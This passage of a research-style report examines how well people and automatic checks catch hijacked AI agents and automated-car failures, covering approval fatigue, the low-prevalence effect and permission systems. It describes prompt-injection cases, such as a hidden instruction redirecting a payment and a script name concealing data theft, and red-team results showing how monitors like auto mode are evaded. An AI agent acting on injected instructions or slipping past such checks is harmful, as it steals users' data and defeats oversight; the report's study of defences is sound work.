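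One task was to add up each gym member's charges, but the agent's code didn't subtract refunds. If a member had paid $50 and received a $50 refund, the code gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. The programmer had to test a charge with a matching refund, or read the code closely enough to see that refunds had no effect.

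Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Most of those who failed had made some effort.

| What the participant did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
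| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect another way. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people ran the example again or asked the agent to check its own work without specifying what to look for. Asking the agent to check itself would be especially risky after a hijack, because the user would be relying on a compromised agent to report the problem. In five cases, the participant produced output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

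Participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed the defect, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident. A user's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked well enough. The Volvo drivers who watched their car approach an obstacle were similarly mistaken about whether they needed to act.

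Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which may mean that they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the figures don't show that slower checking would have caught more defects. But they do suggest that someone who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would need more than an hour and a half extra to review them all carefully.

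Skill helped here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. The two results are compatible because the programmers were looking for errors in code, which experience teaches people to find, whereas the HAT-Lab professionals would first have had to suspect that something was wrong. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the programmers' results.

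Dissanayake and colleagues planted these defects to resemble ordinary mistakes, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch hijacks. The rate also varied by defect, from 9 of 12 for the missing refunds to 1 of 12 for code that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes. An attacker could choose a defect as hard to spot as the gym class error. An attacker could also satisfy every requirement and add something extra, which the researchers didn't test. For example, a program with a backdoor can calculate every refund correctly, and no test based on the written requirements would expose the backdoor.

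Programmers might be more careful in real work than in the study. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that he would check more if the stakes were high, and colleagues often review code for a real product. But real projects are far larger than a single Python function, so there is much more to check.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an assistant citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The programming experiment tested how long such an effect lasts. When a silent defect came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%).

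A single success may therefore be enough to end the extra caution that follows a failure. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). If the extra caution is real, it is brief, like that of the Volvo drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared.

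A hijack would usually follow days or weeks of correct work and would rarely come straight after an obvious mistake, so it is closer to the second situation.

Participants improved after learning that they had missed something. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, mainly because they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice probably accounts for part of this. One participant said that after failing a task he thought he had done well, he suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. Users who miss a well-hidden hijack don't get this feedback.

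## How well people judge approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent waits for an answer to its approval request, so the user has time that a driver lacks. If users still approve dangerous actions, lack of time can't be the main reason.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents because they ask for approval so often. A typical request shows a command the agent wants to run, such as one that runs a program's tests or deletes a folder. Nearly all these commands are harmless, but a hijacked agent might ask to run one that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

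### One dangerous command in each session

Before making an automatic check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran the largest controlled experiment on permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

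Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's catch rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, since every harmless request gives people another reason not to read the next one. The vigilance decrement may contribute too. But testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

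The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to the early figure than the late one, so most testers probably saw the dangerous command fairly early. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Unless breaks restore their attention, which the experiment did not test, 5% may be a better estimate than 13.6% of how they perform by the afternoon.

### What a person adds to the automatic check

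Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could stop a command, then

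catch rate = (937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%.

Adding a person therefore raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. If testers had refused the commands that the check missed as often as any others, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 (13.6%), and the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If none of them had been reading the prompts, the two rates should have been about the same. The gap suggests that the testers who did read had trouble with the same commands as the check, which weakens the argument that people and models fail in different ways. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap among 1,053 unrelated commands, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. One or two difficult commands shown to many testers could account for the gap.

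Willison describes an attack that could fool both a person and a model. The instructions for a software package include a step where the agent fetches some files with a named tool before running the tests, and that tool steals the user's data. Projects often need this kind of preparation, so the command would look routine.

The testers' low catch rate matters more than the overlap, though. A reviewer who refuses about one dangerous command in seven can't add much to a check that already blocks 89%, however much their mistakes differ from the check's. A reviewer who caught 70% of the check's misses would have raised the combined rate to almost 97%. Human review could therefore still be useful if reviewers read carefully, but these testers mostly did not.

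### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic designed this experiment and sells the product that the experiment supports. But the result is close to that of HAT-Lab, an independent study that used quite different tasks. Between 8.6% and 25.0% of users in HAT-Lab perceived a risk, depending on the warning they saw.

A more serious limitation is that the testers were working with unfamiliar code and protecting files and passwords that belonged to nobody they knew. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. They also lacked a user's main advantage, knowing what she wanted the agent to do. A developer working on her own project might recognise at once that she has no reason to contact a particular server.

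The testers' skills are also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, while the caption on its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them "paid developers". Someone who doesn't write code might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully. That could help explain why the rate was only 17% early in a session, but it wouldn't explain the fall to 5%.

The task was also easier because the command was clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the work in progress, whereas an attacker would try to make it fit. The mismatch would have helped the check too, because it compares each action with what the user has requested. The check missed 11% in this experiment, compared with 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

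Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers in this experiment. A tester could have scored 100% by refusing every request, which would be useless in practice. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so it doesn't achieve its catch rate by blocking everything.

### What developers do with their own code

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's August article, up from the 93% it published in March. The rise could be due to growing fatigue or to better models making fewer objectionable requests. The mix of people who see prompts may also have changed, since many users had switched them off.

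Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous and she refused only those. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so if dangerous requests are that rare, nearly all refusals must be for some other reason, such as disliking the agent's approach. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

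This evidence usefully adds to the experiment because it comes from people's own projects. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session. The comparison is consistent with the check being safer, but it can't establish that the check caused the difference.

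Some developers say they are more careful than the experiment suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one description of their habits.

| How they handle requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
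| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People tend to overstate their diligence, and this seems true of the HAT-Lab participants who said they often checked an AI system's output. But developers also said they checked some requests more closely than others, which an average approval rate would hide. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention and could protect them from a crude attack, but a hijacked agent that asked to run a familiar command would get the least scrutiny.

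Many dangerous actions never reach the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. It attributes 80 of those to automatic approval, usually because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. (Some reports involved both.) About 43% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have also exempted from approval tools such as Python, which can run almost any program, so a hijacked agent could do nearly anything without asking them.

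### A game where a third of the commands were threats

People do much better when they expect threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players spend 60 seconds approving or denying a coding agent's commands. The game's developer analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them.

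| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Scheduling a hidden program to run regularly | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a fake package with a familiar-looking name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | Reading the user's cloud passwords | 35.0% |

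The threats that players missed most often are also more useful to attackers, who usually gain more from stealing passwords than from wiping a disk.

Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time, and one that pointed the computer to a company's internal package store 59% of the time. The developer highlighted these two because players often blocked them, so they don't represent the average. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

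Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the script's text appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats hidden behind script names like this 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run unknown code. Real users could be in a worse position because, as scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* points out, an agent may be able to change the script without asking, then request permission only for the familiar command that runs it.

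A developer who studied the command "npm run analyze" for ten minutes would know no more about what it does than she did after a second, unless she opened the script it runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the designs in use and found that most approval prompts show just the raw command on a single line.

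*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people with no software background, who saw plain descriptions instead of commands. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about 8 seconds on each decision.

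Whether participants blocked an unrequested action depended heavily on how helpful it seemed. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. An attacker would prefer an action like the phone call. Participants reported a strong sense of control, although they had let four in ten unrequested actions through.

| Study | Share of requests that were wrong | Wrong requests stopped |
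|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hired testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev, game players | About 34% | 66.3% |
| Yan, people approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |

The game players had roughly six seconds per command and caught almost five times as large a share of the threats as Anthropic's testers, who had no time limit. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, judged different commands and could play more than once. But a shortage of time can't explain why the testers did so much worse. The most obvious explanation is that the players expected a threat every few seconds, while the testers had no reason to expect one.

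### Why people miss what is rare

Research on visual search supports this explanation. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

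Missing rare targets in screening tasks resembles the vigilance decrement, but in classic vigilance tests the signal vanishes after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that in screening tasks the image stays until the searcher decides to move on, as an approval prompt does. People therefore miss rare targets even when they control how long they look.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before saying one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers were about as susceptible to this effect as novices.

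A change in threshold alone can greatly reduce the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer catches. Suppose each request makes her suspicious to some degree, and she refuses it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Dangerous requests tend to raise more suspicion than harmless ones, but some harmless requests raise more than some dangerous ones. She starts with the same refusal rates as Yan's participants, who refused about 60% of wrong actions and 6% of right ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of request, these rates determine how far apart the two curves are.

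Suppose wrong requests become rare and she raises her threshold by one standard deviation. The threshold shifted by about that much in Wolfe's experiment, if a higher threshold caused all the extra misses there. The table shows the results of both thresholds for a month with 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 22% |
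| Share of harmless requests refused | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,990 | About 590 | About 50 |

The reviewer is just as good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but she now misses about eight attacks a month instead of four. She also makes about 540 fewer pointless refusals, and about one in 25 of her refusals is right, up from one in 100. Someone who wants to get her work done has good reason to make this change, and she would probably feel that her judgement had improved.

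Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe failed remedies for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Filming them improved their searching overall but left the effect just as large. The evidence on having two people search is mixed.

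Becker and colleagues had more success when they made targets seem more common. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials in which either half or all of the displays contained one. After each extra trial, the researchers told the students whether they had been right. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. It also depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones. A company could plant fake dangerous commands among its developers' approval prompts, but practice at spotting commands that delete files might not help developers spot a misleading script name.

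We should be cautious about applying this research to coding agents. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if their results were dramatic, so the true effect may be smaller. Searching a picture also differs from reading a command. Most experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, while a developer might go for months without seeing a real attack. The shift grew with the gap in frequency, which suggests that such extreme rarity would make the shift larger still, but few studies have tested this.

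The effect was also stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept confirming how rare targets were. Developers get similar feedback when they approve a command and nothing seems to go wrong. But a well-hidden password theft can go unnoticed too, so the attacks they miss may add to their confidence.

### Interrupting agents and supervising several at once

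Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and more on interrupting the agent while it works, but in Anthropic's usage data even they interrupted only about 9% of turns. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. The Decoder reports that 87% of actions on simple tasks taken through Anthropic's interface for software developers had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Part of this gap may reflect longer chains of actions, which people can't follow step by step. Even so, there is less supervision on the tasks where a wrong action would be harder to recognise.

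Most people so far supervise only one or two agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code activity and recorded the most sessions each user ran at once.

| Most agents running at once | Share of users |
|---|---|
| One or two | 84% |
| Three | 11.4% |
| Four or more | 4.7% |

Even the users who ran several agents spent over 80% of their active time with just one running. Jellyfish Research suggests that human attention may be the limit, but its data can't rule out that users had no need for more. Jellyfish also couldn't count helper agents that Claude Code started within a session, so the true number of agents running at once may be higher.

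In late April, 1,100 people answered Stack Overflow's survey *Agents on a leash* (2026). Of those who described their current setup, 69% used a single agent, and 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The two groups of users differ, and people may also think they are supervising an agent when they only look at its output.

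Running several agents is tiring. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani describes keeping several problems in mind while worrying about mistakes any one agent might be making unnoticed. He cites Willison's remark that working with four agents in parallel leaves him exhausted by 11 in the morning. These are two developers' impressions rather than measurements. More agents would also bring on approval fatigue sooner. If each agent asks for permission 20 times an hour, someone supervising one agent reaches her fiftieth prompt after two and a half hours, while someone supervising four reaches it in less than 40 minutes.

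## Whether better alerts and fewer decisions make human monitoring work

Many people who miss a hijack are using a system that makes it easy to miss. A driver gets no warning, and a programmer gets a hundred prompts that look alike. Designers could warn the driver when she looks away, warn the programmer when something seems wrong, or ask him fewer questions. Each change has a drawback, and some work by having a machine do the noticing instead of the person.

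### Cameras that watch the driver

Many Level 2 cars use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head and start a timer when she looks away from the road. When the timer runs out, the car shows a message, then adds sounds, and some cars eventually slow down. Drivers seem willing to accept these cameras. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners, and 87% said they used theirs on most or all trips. However, frequent use is only weak evidence that the cameras prevent crashes.

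Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in one of these systems, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at almost 75 mph, killing that car's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each time followed by a glance at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The system treated him as attentive because every glance at the road restarted its timer.

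Eight days later, another Mach-E killed two people in Philadelphia. Its driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, but the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. Investigators had another person sit in the same position and look at a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded him as watching the road.

Stricter alert rules would catch some of this inattention. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives top marks only to cars that warn a driver after 3 seconds of looking away (the Ford allowed 5) or after a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that followed this rule should have given him an extra warning. But he had already received a warning 8 seconds before the crash, and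 he looked back at the screen after it.

Crash statistics can't yet show whether better cameras save lives, because differences between companies' figures mostly reflect how they report crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to the US regulator, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB suspects that much of the gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars usually report them automatically, but Ford learned of one of these two crashes from a message board.

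Penalties change what drivers do. In the month-long Tesla trial, Mueller and colleagues recorded 16 lockouts, in which a driver ignored the alerts for so long that the car locked him out of automated steering. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Over the same month, drivers triggered more of the silent first reminders, which carried no penalty. Penalising frequent first reminders as well might make drivers more attentive, but also annoy them.

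Another approach is to keep the driver involved in steering. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering slightly without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would take their hands off the wheel. These are only self-reports, and even holding the wheel gave no clear protection in the Volvo experiments.

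All these measures target the driver's eyes and hands. Mueller and colleagues note that no car on sale can detect what a driver is thinking. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 still hit the obstacle. A good camera might have helped someone like the Uber operator, who was watching her phone, but it would not help a driver who watches the car turn and assumes there is a reason.

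### An alert needs something to raise it

An alert could make users suspicious when they otherwise wouldn't be. In HAT-Lab, an interrupting alert raised the share of participants who perceived a risk from 8.6% to 25%. But the researchers knew where the attacks were because they had planted them. Outside the laboratory, something has to detect the hijack before an alert can warn the user.

A detector that flags 90% of hijacks can stop that 90% by blocking the actions itself. If it alerts users instead and only a quarter of them refuse the action, it stops 22.5% of hijacks. The protection comes from the detector, and leaving the decision to users weakens it.

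Asking a person makes more sense when a detector raises too many false alarms to block actions on its own. Anthropic's check for Claude Code begins with a fast filter, which missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions in a small test and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower model, rather than a person, then reviews the flagged actions. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a person did the second review instead, 10,000 harmless actions would produce about 850 prompts rather than 40 blocked actions. A perfect reviewer would catch about ten more of every hundred dangerous actions than the second model does, but a person reading 850 needless prompts would probably miss some.

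In a car, the alert also has to come early. *PADA-AD Test* gives drivers 8 seconds between the alert and a collision, which its designers considered long enough to understand the scene and decide what to do. At 100 km/h, the obstacle is 221 metres away when the alert sounds. A sudden wrong turn doesn't give drivers that much warning. Drivers also can't count on a car's existing warnings. The NTSB found that the Fords' collision warnings and automatic brakes probably couldn't handle approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night.

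A separate system could check the car's intended path against the pedestrians its sensors have detected, and warn the driver if any are in the way. But a system that did this reliably could brake by itself, and would do so sooner than she could.

### Planted attacks

Real guns and bombs rarely appear in luggage, so software at many airports occasionally inserts a stored picture of one into the X-ray image of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that screeners get a message when they find or miss a planted item, and when they raise an alarm with no planted item present.

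The planted items make threats seem more common and give screeners feedback on their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are too rare to provide this feedback. The planted items may also make screeners search more thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

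The measured benefits come mainly from laboratories, where extra targets helped Becker's students and feedback helped programmers find more defects. Measuring the benefit at airports is harder because real bombs are so rare. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn that some planted images look artificial. A screener who learns to recognise fakes will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

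Planting fake attacks among approval prompts is technically easy, and Anthropic did it once per session in its experiment with hired testers. But the method suits people who already receive few prompts, because others would need too many fake attacks. If a user sees 10,000 requests a month and 10 are real attacks, a company would have to add about 190 fake ones to bring attacks, real and fake, to 2% of requests, and people still detect attacks poorly when they are that rare. Reaching 10% would take 1,100. If the user sees only 80 requests a month, nine fake attacks are enough to reach 10%.

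They don't suit drivers. A carmaker can't steer a customer towards a barrier to find out whether she is paying attention.

### Delay, undo and restricted permissions

Other designs give people more time or reduce the damage an agent can do. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking for approval or running its automatic check, because developers can inspect the changes later and restore earlier versions. This gives them days instead of seconds to catch a bad edit. Someone still has to review the changes, though, and restoring files doesn't undo the theft of a password.

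A delay works only if the person looks before it ends. Suppose an email assistant holds each outgoing message for an hour, and its user opens the outbox every two hours. If the assistant is hijacked and writes to a stranger, the user has about an even chance of looking in time, and he then has to recognise that message among the others.

Restricted permissions don't depend on anyone noticing a hijacking. A sandbox is a software enclosure that limits which files an agent can change and which computers it can contact. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes one for Claude Code that reduces permission prompts and confines changes to the folder where the agent started and its subfolders. But Anthropic says that every new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring wider network access breaks the isolation.

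Restrictions also have to be specific enough to separate a legitimate action from a malicious one. In an example from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an assistant reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect the user's Spotify payment to another account. Both actions use the same tool for changing scheduled payments, so a rule that applies to the whole tool would have to allow both or block both.

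The researchers tested five systems that decide which actions an agent may take, using 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They counted an attack as allowed if the system would have permitted every action the attack needed, whether or not the agent would have obeyed the attacker. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions.

| System | How it decides | Attacks allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
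|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Judges each action | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | Writes permissions once per task | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | Lists allowed actions and updates the list during the task | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant | Predicts whether the user would allow each action | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where information came from | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |

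Allowing only the tools each task needed, with no limit on how the agent used them, would have let through 99 of the 609 attacks. CaMeL let through far fewer, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell by about 22 percentage points. Tighter control doesn't always reduce task completion so much, since Progent let through fewer attacks than AC4A and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

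Auto mode's figure is the least certain. The researchers had to instruct Claude to propose each action, which it sometimes didn't do, and auto mode received each action without the steps that would normally come before it.

When Sharma and colleagues gave the Permission Assistant a history of correct decisions on other tasks, it allowed only 4 attacks, though it also refused more of the actions that tasks required. A real user's history would contain mistakes, but the result suggests that users' knowledge can protect them even when they aren't watching the agent, which may be a better way to involve them.

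### Stopping when nobody answers

A Level 3 car stops by itself if its driver doesn't answer a takeover request. Software can also default to stopping when nobody responds. An action that needs approval doesn't go ahead if nobody answers the prompt, and when Claude Code runs with no user present, it shuts down after repeated blocks. The delayed email, however, goes out if the user does nothing. Holding it until the user approved it would be safer but more tedious.

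This principle protects against an absent supervisor much better than against a hidden attack. The car stops because it has detected that it needs help, and a hijacked car may never detect that. Stopping is also risky on a fast road. All three people killed in the Ford crashes were drivers of stationary vehicles in motorway lanes. Most Level 2 cars that slow down for an unresponsive driver also keep steering automatically, which doesn't help if an attacker has corrupted the steering.

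### Asking only about plans and irreversible actions

Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but approving a plan helps only if software then holds the agent to it. An agent usually writes its plan before it reads the material containing the attack. The man in the office would approve a plan to summarise his inbox, and the assistant would open the malicious newsletter afterwards. CaMeL does something like holding the agent to its plan, and its results show that this improves security but reduces the number of tasks the agent completes.

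If an agent must ask a person before taking an irreversible action, the person can still stop the action after the agent has been hijacked. Someone has to define which actions qualify. Sharma and colleagues grade unnecessary actions by whether the user can undo them and whom they affect. They give a weight of 1 to reading a file or writing a draft, 3 to a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 to an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 to an irreversible action that affects others or moves money. These weights are a judgement, but a designer could reserve prompts for actions weighted 27.

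The prompt would also need enough detail for the user to tell the theft from the rent increase, since "Change a scheduled payment?" describes both. Naming the Spotify payment and the unfamiliar account would give the user a good reason to refuse.

Some developers already divide their attention this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses the automatic check for all his own code but personally reviews anything Claude sends to other teams. A manager at Garner Health has set the check never to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, verifies each action himself when Claude works on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples show that the arrangement is practical but not that it stops attacks.

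No published experiment seems to have measured how often people refuse a hijacked action when they receive only two or three requests a day. They should suffer less approval fatigue. But if someone sees 80 requests a month and one real attack a year, only 1 in 960 requests is an attack, so it will still surprise them.

### How well automatic checks resist attacks

Many of these remedies depend on a machine noticing the attack, so the machine's reliability matters more than the person's. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios containing injected instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times.

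| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zeros are weak evidence that the check works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The Codex results are better evidence of what a check can add, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%.

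Repeating a scenario ten times also adds less information than testing ten new ones. Even if 4% of all such scenarios could defeat auto mode, a sample of 72 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who adapted them to the newer models might do better. The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

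Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check more directly in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures include attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. At a starting rate of 12 misses per 100 attacks, that would leave about 8.

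Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists remaining difficulties, including deciding what counts as a user authorising an action and how much context to give a check, since extra context also exposes it to injected instructions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, its check refused 99.3% of artificial injection attacks involving stolen secrets, uploads to outsiders and malicious code. The rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added attacks that deleted or altered data, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. They warn that testers have misled the check into approving commands, and that it should not be treated as a security guarantee.

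Later independent results are less favourable to auto mode than the zeros in Trajectory Labs' tests. In late August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to make Claude Code run harmful software with auto mode on. In a few runs, the check blocked Claude's attempt to shut that software down. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the attack worked in three or four of every five runs, though the sample was very small. Crosley adds that Trajectory Labs' scenarios did not include this attack, so both results can be correct. The attack was not strictly a prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction from the attacker.

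In Sharma and colleagues' test, auto mode would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks, or 12.7%. That is close to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in Anthropic's experiment with testers and to Apollo's 7% to 12%. These tests used very different attacks, but together they suggest that the check alone misses roughly one dangerous action in ten. The rates near zero were measured with a resistant model and a check working together.

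### When the check calls a person

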